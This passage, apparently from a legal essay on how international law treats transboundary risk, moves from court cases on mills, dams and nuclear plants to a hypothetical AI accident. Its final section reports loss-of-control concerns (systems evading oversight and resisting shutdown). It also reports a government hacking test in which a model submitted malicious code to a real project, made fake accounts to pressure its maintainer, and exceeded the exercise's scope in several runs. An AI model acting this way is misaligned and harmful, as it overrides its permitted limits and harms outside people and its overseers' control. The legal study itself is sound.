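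In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice received reports from experts on both sides and from consultants to the International Finance Corporation, a World Bank body lending to the project. Argentina wanted the court to consider each author's independence and the quality of the work, while Uruguay wanted it to give special weight to the lender's consultants. The court declined to rank the sources and said it would determine the facts itself. It also complained that some experts had addressed it as counsel, which meant nobody could question them as witnesses.

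In the dispute over the river's currents, for example, Argentina had used a three-dimensional model and taken sonar readings at ten depths for about a year, while the company's assessment had used a two-dimensional model. The judges saw no need to examine which method was better. They noted instead that both sides accepted that the river often flowed backwards.

This caution is understandable in judges who are not scientists, but it favours the host. If a court sets aside whatever the experts dispute, the side with the burden of proof loses. The neighbour usually has to prove the size of the risk, so a host could win just by keeping a credible disagreement among experts going.

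The ICJ did better in its 2014 judgment on Australia's challenge to Japan's whaling in the Antarctic. Both sides' experts faced cross-examination, and the judges asked whether the design of Japan's programme was reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, without having to settle the science themselves. A court could similarly ask whether a reasonable government with these reports would have licensed the laboratory's work on these terms. If three of five competent reviewers put the chance of escape above 1%, the government might still be right to believe the other two, but it would have to explain why it took no extra precautions in case those two were wrong.

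### What precaution adds

The precautionary principle, on which Judge Weeramantry relied in 1995, is meant for this kind of uncertainty. Under its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The International Law Commission drew on this principle when it wrote, in its commentary on Article 3, that the duty of prevention could involve acting "by way of abundant caution" before the science is certain.

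In this form, the principle removes an excuse for ignoring a warning, but the neighbour still needs some reason to think the threat is real.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether precaution is customary law, partly because the principle is vague. The philosopher Per Sandin counted nineteen versions of it in 1999. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities argued that precaution was customary law, and the United States replied that it was only an "approach". In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide the question. Townley regards precaution as mainly a decision-making tool rather than an obligation. In 2011, however, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal observed a trend towards making it part of customary law.

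In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice discussed precaution as part of due diligence. Caroline Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the court as saying unequivocally that the precautionary principle applies where the science is uncertain. This makes the older dispute over whether precaution is itself customary law less important. Due diligence is already a customary standard, so a threatened state can argue, without proving a separate custom, that a careful government takes precautions under uncertainty.

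*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. Its premise is that experts disagree about the probability of human extinction from AI but generally agree that it is above zero. That agreement gives a claim little support, because the probability is also above zero for a great many other activities. The size of the harm can make up for a low probability, but a claimant still has to give reasons to think the probability is more than negligible.

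A separate dispute is whether precaution shifts the burden of proof. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, notes that this shift is one of several interpretations of the principle. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, put the burden on whoever proposes the activity. In its June 2001 draft, the International Law Commission wrote that the state of origin should bear a greater burden of proving that it had complied with its duties, but the final commentary on Article 3 does not contain that sentence. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges accepted that precaution might help them interpret the treaty, but they did not accept that it reversed the burden of proof.

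The judges were right if the alternative was to make the host prove its activity safe. Nobody can prove that a laboratory will never leak, so such a rule would in practice give the neighbour the veto that the *Lac Lanoux* arbitrators refused to Spain. The Commission's draft was more sensible because it concerned the host's compliance. The host knows what it inspected and found, and can prove this far more easily than its neighbour can disprove it.

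### A peril that is far off but certain

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared for its drinking water and wetlands. It later pleaded necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea.

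The judges held that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril, and that "imminent" means much more than possible. But they added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already known to be certain and inevitable. For example, slow contamination of an aquifer might qualify if chemists could show that it was bound to reach the wells in fifty years.

Hungary could not show anything like this. Some of the dangers at Nagymaros depended on how the power plants would run, which the two governments had not finally settled. Erosion of the riverbed might have threatened Budapest's water supply, but people digging for building materials had already deepened the bed before 1980. Hungary could also have added gravel to the river or treated the water, even if that cost more. For Gabčíkovo, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989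 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction finished. The judges took this as a sign that nobody had established a peril, although Hungary could get the evidence it needed only by first accepting the danger.

A host state would quote this judgment against its neighbour, because a 0.1% chance of disaster is far from certain. But Hungary was asking the court to excuse its own breach of a treaty, and the judges stressed that necessity is an exceptional defence. A neighbour that demands an assessment or better containment is not breaching any obligation. If it had to meet the same test, the part of Article 2 that covers a low probability of disaster would have no effect. The test would matter if the neighbour broke a treaty to protect itself, for instance by blocking shipments to the laboratory in breach of a trade agreement.

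### When individuals complain of a risk

Human-rights bodies have more experience with complaints about risk, and their decisions show what evidence of a risk has persuaded international decision-makers. But their tests are for complaints by individuals, usually against their own government, and do not determine when one state can bring a claim against another.

In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about the same French underground tests that New Zealand tried to bring before the ICJ in 1995. They relied on their rights to life and to family life. The committee required them to show that France had already affected those rights or that there was a "real threat" that it would. Their lawyer argued that cancers could take ten to thirty years to appear. France replied that levels of radioactive caesium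 in French Polynesia were a third of those in France itself. The committee found that the complainants had not substantiated their claim.

The complainants also alleged that the explosions would fracture the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. The UN Human Rights Committee observed that scientists disagreed sharply about this and that it could not determine who was right. The complaint failed without a ruling on how likely such an accident was. This is almost the reverse of precaution, because the scientific disagreement counted against the people exposed to the danger.

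The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) concerned an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women. They argued that Switzerland exposed them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The judges said the court normally examines a violation only after it has happened. In highly exceptional cases, a person can complain of a future violation, but needs "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally.

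For climate cases, the judges set a two-part test for individuals. The person must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change, and must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The four women failed this test because, although the judges accepted that heatwaves affected some of the women's quality of life, they did not find that any of them had a critical condition that available precautions could not relieve. The association could proceed without showing that its members would pass the individual test, and the court found that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life.

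The judges set such a high threshold because climate change affects everyone, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not let people sue on behalf of the public. This reason does not apply to a threatened state, which represents its public and does not have to predict which of its citizens would die. The state would probably still need evidence stronger than suspicion.

The European Court of Human Rights also recalled that exposure to a serious environmental risk can sometimes be enough to bring a complaint within the right to private and family life. It cited *Hardy and Maile*, a 2012 case about liquefied gas terminals in a Welsh harbour. No disaster had occurred, but the right applied because one could affect people living nearby. The residents still lost, because the judges found that Britain had regulated the terminals properly. The outcome therefore depended on the government's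 care, much as it would in a claim between states on the diligence reading.

### A danger with no past accidents

Townley distinguishes "known" risks, which people can measure, from "unknown" ones, where they lack information about the likelihood or the effects. Russian roulette is a known risk, and introducing a foreign species into an ecosystem is an unknown one. Most dangers lie somewhere between, but one that has never materialised is close to the unknown end, and the host state will point out that no harm has occurred.

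A clean safety record may prove very little. Suppose that twenty similar laboratories have each operated for ten years without an escape, which makes 200 laboratory-years. Even if each laboratory had a 1.5% chance of an escape every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no escapes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record can therefore rule out only annual risks of about 1.5% or more per laboratory. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without an escape. These figures assume that the laboratories are equally safe and that one failure does not make another more likely. The record does not help the neighbour either, because it is also consistent with a risk of nearly zero.

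Engineers deal with this by breaking an accident into steps. If the laboratory's air filter fails once in a hundred years, and the backup fails one time in ten, the chance of an escape is 0.1% a year. But if both run on the same power supply, which fails once in fifty years, the chance is at least 2%. The neighbour may not be able to prove either figure, but it can ask whether the two systems share a power supply, and a host that does not know has probably not been diligent.

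This method works less well when nobody understands the danger well enough to list the steps, as with some of the risks experts attribute to advanced AI. There is also no normal level of risk for comparison, unlike in *Lac Lanoux*. A court would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a plausible account of how the disaster could happen, experiments that support part of that account, or warnings from experts with nothing to gain by giving them.

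Such evidence could show that a properly informed observer would take the danger seriously, which should be enough to require an assessment. It is much harder to show that the host's precautions are inadequate, because that depends on how large the risk is. If an honest assessment produces estimates ranging from 0.001% to 5%, neither Article 2 nor any judgment so far determines which estimate a good government should act on.

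## What a threatened state can obtain before an accident

A threatened state has a fair chance of getting information, talks, an assessment of the risk and a ruling that its neighbour acted unlawfully. A permanent halt to the dangerous activity is much harder to win, and compensation for having been in danger is almost impossible to get. Even if the state proves a breach, the activity may continue. Uruguay kept its mill after breaking a treaty, and Costa Rica kept its road after breaking customary law.

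### Information, talks and a joint study

A state that can point to a risk of significant harm can demand information and talks under the customary duties to notify and consult, or under a treaty with similar terms. Courts have been fairly willing to order such cooperation, even at an early stage and on little evidence.

In October 2001 Britain authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from mixed oxides (MOX) of plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and began an arbitration under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, complaining that Britain had neither assessed the plant properly nor cooperated. Setting up an arbitral panel takes months, and in the meantime the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, can order provisional measures if the matter is urgent. Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend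 the authorisation before the operators brought in plutonium that December.

Britain called the risk of pollution infinitesimally small and promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material before the following summer. The judges recorded this promise and refused to stop the plant, because they saw no urgency in the short time before the arbitrators took over. But they thought prudence and caution required the two governments to cooperate. On 3 December, ITLOS (2001) ordered them to consult at once, exchange further information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the plant's risks or effects, and devise measures against pollution as appropriate.

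The plant started up on schedule. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should have kept the dispute within the European Community's own legal system. Ireland then dropped the case, so it never got a ruling on whether Britain had been careful enough.

Malaysia obtained more two years later. It wanted Singapore to suspend work extending its coast into the Straits of Johor, at Tuas and around the island of Pulau Tekong. The judges again refused a general halt. They found only that the works "may have adverse effects on the marine environment", but this was enough for ITLOS (2003) to order unanimously that the two countries set up a group of independent experts to study the effects. The tribunal also ordered Singapore not to build in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

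Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, stressed that the work could continue and that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study. But the experts found harmful effects, including pollution of Malaysian coastal waters. In April 2005 the governments signed a settlement under which Singapore changed the design of part of the shoreline.

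A joint study is probably the most useful thing a state has won from a court on the strength of feared harm. Argentina lost most of its case over the pulp mill because each side had its own experts and the judges would not choose between them. Malaysia and Singapore had to appoint one group together, so Singapore could not win merely by keeping a scientific disagreement alive. The order was also cheap for Singapore to obey, which may be why every judge supported it. (The neighbour of a virus laboratory could not easily follow Malaysia to Hamburg, because the convention covers the sea.)

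### What a declaration is worth

A court can declare a breach only if a breach has occurred, the court has jurisdiction, and the declaration would still serve some practical purpose. In *Nuclear Tests*, France's promise to stop atmospheric testing removed that purpose, and the case ended before any ruling on the law. But a court can still declare a breach that is already over, as in *Pulp Mills*.

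A threatened state has to show that the breach came before the harm, and this may have become easier. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if somebody commits genocide or a related crime. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reports that the court now recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. This removes much of the best authority for the view that a breach requires harm. But it has not yet helped a state that only feared a genocide. The court had found that Myanmar committed one, as Tun Khin (2026) recounts in *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling*.

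A declaration against the laboratory's host would bind the host, which could no longer maintain that its conduct was lawful, but it would not make anyone safer by itself. If the virus later escaped, the neighbour would start its claim for damages with the breach already established. The declaration would also remove most of the legal risk of taking countermeasures.

### Stopping the breach or stopping the laboratory

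Under Article 30 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that is still breaking an obligation must stop doing so. Lawyers call this cessation. It ends the unlawful conduct, which may be only a small part of the activity that frightens the neighbour:

| What the host did wrong | What ends the breach | Can the laboratory carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| It never assessed the risk | A proper assessment | Yes, unless the assessment reveals a need for precautions that the host then fails to take |
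| It told the neighbour nothing | Notification and genuine talks | Yes |
| It tolerated faulty containment | Repairs and inspections | Only with adequate containment |
| It licensed work that a treaty bans | Withdrawal of the licence | No |

The ICJ can order governments to carry out overdue duties. In 2012 it told Senegal to submit Hissène Habré's case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him. A neighbour could ask the court to order an overdue assessment, but it would have to distinguish its case from the San Juan road judgment. There the court refused such an order because the missing assessment was no longer affecting Nicaragua's rights. The road had already done most of its damage to the hillside. The neighbour of a laboratory that works with a lethal virus every day would have a better case, because the danger continues and the neighbour still lacks the information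 it needs to protect itself.

It is less clear whether work must stop during the assessment. An assessment is meant to inform a decision before anyone runs the risk, so a host state that keeps the laboratory open while it studies the risk has arguably not stopped the breach. The Articles on Prevention also support suspending work, but only where appropriate and for a reasonable period.

The ICJ will order a halt when an activity is itself unlawful. In 2014 it found that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify for the treaty exception for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. The order ended that programme but did not prevent a revised one. Japan stopped for one season, then resumed Antarctic whaling in late 2015 under a redesigned programme. It also excluded disputes about marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

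No rule bans most kinds of dangerous research. A neighbour that wants the laboratory closed would have to argue that no available precaution is good enough, so the host can take proper care only by stopping the work. No state has won such a case. The *Trail Smelter* regime supports a more modest request, that the laboratory operate only under stated conditions and shut down when it cannot meet them.

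### Promises not to do it again

Article 30 also requires a wrongdoer to offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". The leading example is *LaGrand* (2001), which is better known for the court's holding that provisional measures are binding, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* recounts. Arizona had executed two German brothers without telling them in time of their right to contact their consulate. Germany wanted an assurance that this would not happen again.

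The United States described a large programme to train police and prosecutors, and the judges held that its commitment to this programme met Germany's request. They added that if the United States failed again in a case with a severe penalty, an apology would not be enough and it would have to review the conviction and sentence.

Since then the court has mostly refused to order assurances, relying on the same presumption of good faith as in *Pulp Mills*. The neighbour therefore needs evidence against that presumption, such as proof that the host licensed three laboratories without assessments. It should also ask for something it can check, such as an inspection every six months, because a general promise to respect international law adds nothing to the host's existing duty.

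### Orders while the case is pending

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the court order provisional measures when circumstances require. Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) traces how the judges built up five conditions between 1972 and 2009:

1. The court appears at first sight (*prima facie*) to have jurisdiction.
2. The rights that the claimant wants to protect are plausible.
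3. The measures it asks for have a link to those rights.
4. There is a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning harm to those rights that the final judgment could not undo.
5. The matter is urgent, because the risk is real and imminent and the harm could come before the final judgment.

In an opinion published with an order in a dispute between Mexico and Ecuador (ICJ, 2024), one judge called these conditions "certainly cumulative", so a state must meet all of them.

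Suppose the laboratory's neighbour has a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction, and has already put its accusation to the host state. Its right to a proper assessment is surely plausible, now that the court has recognised the duty to carry one out. A right to be free of all exposure is much more doubtful. It is hard to be exact because the content of the plausibility test remains unclear. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the test in the court's genocide cases.

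A request for an interim order can fail if it is linked too closely to the final claim. In 2013 Nicaragua asked for an order that Costa Rica hand over its assessment of the road. The judges refused because Nicaragua wanted the same thing from the final judgment, so granting the request would have decided the case in advance. The neighbour should therefore seek the assessment in the final judgment and ask now for something that keeps the assessment useful, such as a pause in the most dangerous experiments.

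Ten million deaths would be irreparable, so the parties would argue mostly about urgency. If the chance of an escape is 0.1% a year and the case takes four years, the chance of one before judgment is about 0.4%. No decision settles whether that is a "real" risk. The host would cite the 2006 order in *Pulp Mills*, where the judges refused to suspend construction because the mills would not operate for at least another year and Argentina had not shown that building them was itself an imminent threat. Today's wording is also stricter than the 1973 test, which required only that the evidence did not exclude damage.

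A threatened state has good support in a 2018 case in which Iran challenged American sanctions that kept its airlines from buying spare parts. Nobody could show that an airliner was about to crash, and the chance on any one flight must have been tiny. The International Court of Justice nevertheless unanimously ordered the United States to let through parts and services needed for civil aviation safety, because the restrictions could endanger passengers' lives. In other cases the court has treated a danger as urgent if the harmful act can "occur at any moment", which covers a laboratory leak but not pollution from an unfinished mill.

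"Imminent" should mean that the accident could happen during the case, not that it probably will, because otherwise the court could never protect anyone against an unlikely catastrophe, however large. But a claimant would be unwise to rely on this reading alone. It should also explain what makes the next few years dangerous, such as a new series of experiments or a filter that has just failed.

The host can also try to remove the urgency with a promise. In 2024 Ecuador assured the court that it would protect Mexico's embassy in Quito, and the court refused Mexico's request for provisional measures without examining jurisdiction, plausibility or the link between the rights claimed and the measures requested. According to Verfassungsblog, this was one of three recent refusals in which the court skipped some of the usual steps. The neighbour should press for a promise that names the work to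 be suspended and the date it may resume. If the host breaks that promise, the neighbour can go back to the court with a stronger case.

A state may also be more likely to succeed if it asks for a narrower order. In 2011 Pakistan tried to stop an Indian hydroelectric project on a tributary of the Indus. The arbitrators let India continue with tunnels and temporary works but barred permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river's full flow from being restored. This protected Pakistan against the one step that would have been hard to reverse, and it delayed India only a little. A court might similarly let the laboratory continue its ordinary research and forbid only the experiments that could make the virus spread more easily.

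### Money for monitoring and protection

A state that has only been exposed to a risk usually has no damage to claim for. No international court has accepted a claim against the host state for the probability of an accident multiplied by the likely loss, and the *Trail Smelter* tribunal refused a much simpler charge for exposure. If the accident never happened, the threatened state would have been paid for a loss it did not suffer. A fine might deter careless governments, but the ICJ does not award punitive damages.

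Money a threatened state has already spent on protecting itself is different, because it is an actual loss. The best guide is the ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018). Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected wetland, clearing 6.19 hectares and felling nearly 300 trees. In 2015 the court found that the land belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. Costa Rica claimed $6.7 million and received nearly $379,000, as DW reported in *Nicaragua must pay Costa Rica for wetlands damage* (2018). About $123,000 was for the wetland, $236,000 was for Costa Rica's expenses, and the rest was interest.

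For each expense, the judges wanted evidence of the amount and a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link to Nicaragua's wrongful conduct. Costa Rica recovered the following:

- the fuel and maintenance for flights to inspect the wetland, but not the insurance, or flights that carried journalists;
- the full $15,804 cost of a United Nations satellite report on the damage, and a third of the cost of a later report, because only one of its three parts was relevant;
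- $15,960 of the $160,704 that it had spent on satellite images, because many covered far more land than necessary and some invoices did not identify the area at all;
- $152,373 for a dyke across one of the channels, including surplus materials, since it was reasonable to bring too much to such a remote place;
- $33,042 for flights to check that the dyke was working.

The state recovered nothing for the regular salaries of its officials, whom it would have paid anyway, though the judges would have allowed overtime or extra staff. They also rejected the largest item in its claim, about $3.1 million to staff two police posts, because the posts served border security in general.

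For a threatened state, the most encouraging part of the award is the compensation for the dyke. Costa Rica built the dyke to prevent further harm, under a provisional order that allowed it to take protective measures, and received more for building and checking it than for the damaged wetland. But Nicaragua had already invaded Costa Rican territory and cut down trees there, and nobody has yet recovered such costs for exposure to a risk alone.

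The reasoning could extend to costs incurred before an accident. If the host unlawfully withholds an assessment and the neighbour pays for its own, the breach caused the expense, whether or not a virus ever escapes. The host would reply that the neighbour chose to spend the money. A government planning such a claim should account for this spending separately from the first day and buy only what the breach makes necessary. A claim for the cost of studying this laboratory's leaks would have a chance, but one for a national stockpile of masks would probably fail for the same reason as the claim for the police posts.

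A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars from the Soviet Union, chiefly for finding and removing the debris, and recovered half through diplomacy in 1981. The payment was largely for removing a hazard, but one that had already landed on Canadian territory.

### An opinion without a defendant

If the host has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, the neighbour can try to get an advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the court any legal question, and other UN bodies may ask about matters within their own work if the Assembly has authorised them. No particular state has to consent. Britain objected that a request about the Chagos Islands was really about its own dispute with Mauritius, but in 2019 the court answered it and found that Britain had to end its administration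 of the islands as rapidly as possible.

An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, and a state needs votes in the General Assembly to request one. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion with the support of more than 130 countries. The Assembly asked its questions in 2023, and the court answered in July 2025. According to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024, updated 2026), the Assembly called on states in May 2026 to comply with the obligations the court had identified, and asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance. Eight countries voted against, including the United States and Russia.

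Much depends on how the Assembly words the question. In the climate request, the question about legal consequences covered only states that had already caused harm. A threatened state should ask what consequences follow when a government has failed to take care but no harm has occurred. It should probably also ask about a type of activity rather than one laboratory. That makes it easier to win votes, and the court is less likely to decline on the ground that it would be settling a particular dispute without the defendant's consent.

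### Pressure without a court

An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations but that the law excuses as a response to another state's breach. The neighbour might suspend the host's landing rights under an aviation treaty until the host assesses the laboratory. The neighbour does not need a court's permission, but the Articles on State Responsibility require it to call on the host to comply, and normally to give notice and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and must end when the host complies.

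There must also be a breach, and the neighbour acts at its own risk. If a court later finds that the host was careful enough, the neighbour is the one that broke the law. A missing assessment is therefore a much safer basis than a disputed judgement about air filters. (Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting voluntary aid or recalling an ambassador, needs no breach at all.)

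Proportionality is hard to judge before any harm has occurred. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The host will describe the injury as a missing document, while the neighbour will describe it as a threat to millions of lives. When Hungary abandoned its part of the Danube dams, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its own canal, and the ICJ held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate even though Hungary had broken the treaty. Countermeasures may not involve force, however high the stakes, so the neighbour could not justify bombing the laboratory as a countermeasure.

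## The rules applied to the risk of an AI accident

Suppose a company in State A is training a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The government of State B, which has no such company, fears that people will lose control of a system and be unable to shut it down, or that a system will malfunction and kill thousands of people abroad, for example by disabling a power grid. Neither has happened. State A tests new models if companies volunteer them, but it issues no licences, sends no inspectors, and has never assessed what harm an accident might cause in other countries.

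As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally accused another of breaking international law by letting a company build dangerous AI, or to have asked the UN General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion on the issue. So State B would have to build its case from rules that courts developed in cases about smoke, rivers and mines.

### Four versions of the claim

If State B argues that exposure alone violates its sovereignty, it is in the same position as the laboratory's neighbour, because nothing has entered its territory except products that its own citizens chose to use. Its claim is stronger if an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a computer in State B. Nobody there consented to the break-in, which makes it a little like fall-out on Australian soil. But the complaint would cover only the break-in, and State A would deny that the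 break-in was its act.

A judge who required proof of damage, as Ignacio-Pinto did, would dismiss the claim at once. State B could recover at most the cost of repairing the computer, and it could not sue over the catastrophe until it happened.

Under the third position, which requires proper care, the claim can proceed to the harder questions of what State A should have foreseen and what it should have done.

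Under the fourth position, State A owes its duty to take care to all states, so State B does not have to show that it is in more danger than the others. State B could hardly show this, because a system that nobody controls would threaten every state. The ICJ's climate opinion supports the fourth position by analogy, but no court has extended its reasoning to AI.

### Does software have physical consequences?

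The Articles on Prevention cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Fumes and viruses clearly qualify. It is less clear that an AI accident would, because an AI model is a file of numbers and much of the harm that State B fears would cross the border as data.

State A would read the words "physical consequences" strictly. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. Training a model takes a building full of processors that use a lot of electricity and give off heat, but State B's complaint is about the risk of an AI accident.

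State B would reply that the Commission chose these words to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, and that a blackout in which hospital patients die is nothing like a change in interest rates. Two attacks described in Sayapin's *International Law for a Fragile World* show that code can have physical effects far from its source. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, first directed at Ukrainian infrastructure, spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage, disrupting shipping and drug production. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies in the United States. Both attacks were deliberate, so neither shows that AI will cause such harm by accident.

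The two readings give different results for different accidents:

| Accident | Strict reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-run laboratory in State A leaks a virus | Covered | Covered |
| An AI agent disables State B's power grid and patients die | Not covered | Covered |
| Someone uses an AI system's instructions to make and release a virus | Doubtful, because a person chose to release it | Doubtful, for the same reason |
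| AI trading systems crash State B's stock market | Not covered | Not covered |

The wider reading is better because it fits the Commission's reason for the limit, but no court has adopted it for software.

State B could also rely directly on customary law, since the limits in the Articles are not binding, but the benefit is limited. The ICJ has mostly described the duty of prevention as protecting the environment, and a power grid is not obviously part of the environment. *Corfu Channel* is broader, but it concerns a state knowingly allowing acts against other states' rights, which fits an attack by a hacker better than a malfunctioning program.

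Governments already disagree about whether states have a binding duty of due diligence over cyberattacks. The Netherlands and Japan accept one, while Britain and the United States stated in 2021 that they had not seen enough state practice to establish it. The American position is a problem for State B because many of the leading AI companies are American. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care, including against malfunctions, when they allow people to develop AI agents on their territory, and that qualification seems about right.

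### A duty drawn from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. The right to life protects people however the danger reaches them, so State B would not have to prove physical consequences in the Commission's sense. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

Their first step, which is arguable at best, is to extend precaution beyond the environment. In support, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety. They also cite two sources against this extension. In 2006 a trade panel knew of no authoritative international decision that recognised precaution as general or customary law, and in 2007 the lawyer Arie Trouwborst wrote that it applied only to the environment.

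The paper places extinction from AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that precaution applies to it. But the seabed chamber, on which the paper relies, required "plausible indications of potential risks", and a dispute among experts is not itself such an indication. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. That answer concerns what could happen and doesn't show how likely it is.

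The right to life helps State B more. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee reads this right as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The committee considers that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies, a point Druzin and colleagues stress. Its general comments carry weight but do not bind states. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. But in its leading cases, on a methane explosion at a Turkish rubbish tip and mudslides in a Russian town, people had died before anyone complained to the court.

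The duty must also protect people abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which states can be held responsible for significant damage that activities in their territory cause to people abroad. They conclude too quickly that this clearly covers AI. The opinion was about environmental damage, and other courts have been more cautious. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint by young people from Portugal about emissions from 32 other countries, because the young people were not within those countries' jurisdiction.

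Even if the duty exists, it does not automatically give State B a claim. Druzin and colleagues look mainly to human rights bodies for enforcement, where complaints usually come from individuals. But the European Convention on Human Rights lets one member state sue another, and the victims need not be the claimant's own citizens. In 1967 Denmark, Norway and Sweden brought a case against Greece over its treatment of Greeks. If both states belonged to the convention, State B could complain that State A was endangering State A's own residents, who would die in the same accident. This would avoid the problem of jurisdiction over people abroad, though State B would still have to prove the danger.

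Outside Europe the options are worse. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one state can complain about another only if both have accepted the procedure, which leads at most to conciliation. The United States has accepted it, but China has not ratified the treaty, so other states cannot use the procedure against China.

### The company's acts and the government's omissions

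The actions of an AI agent are not directly attributable to a state, as Just Security points out, and neither is a company's carelessness. State B therefore has to base its claim on the government's own omissions.

Sayapin considers this focus on identifiable actors a general weakness of international law. He argues that AI loosens the link between human decisions and their results, because the harm arises from interactions among many designers, operators and systems. This is a serious difficulty for a state that sues after an accident and has to trace what went wrong, but it matters less for a state that sues beforehand. State B complains that a particular government never required an assessment, and it can prove this without understanding how a neural network works internally.

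The same difficulty arises when development is spread across several countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the foreign developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. State B's claim against State A is therefore stronger when it concerns training and security inside State A than when it concerns what third parties elsewhere later do with the model.

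Sometimes the government itself creates the risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, is part of a British government department. If one of its tests harms someone abroad, the foreign state can complain about Britain's own conduct and does not need to show that Britain failed to regulate a company.

### What State A should have foreseen

The *International AI Safety Report* makes it hard for State A to plead ignorance of the danger. The states at the AI summit at Bletchley, England, commissioned this series of reports (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. If State A nominated one, it can hardly deny having heard of loss of control over AI.

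The report, published in February 2026, helps both sides. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it describes how people might lose control of systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, but it adds that experts differ widely on how likely this is. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records the report's finding that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. State A would cite the lack of capabilities, while State B would cite the improvement because it is worried about a model still in training.

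Government tests provide more direct evidence. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without safeguards against hacking. In the worst result, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

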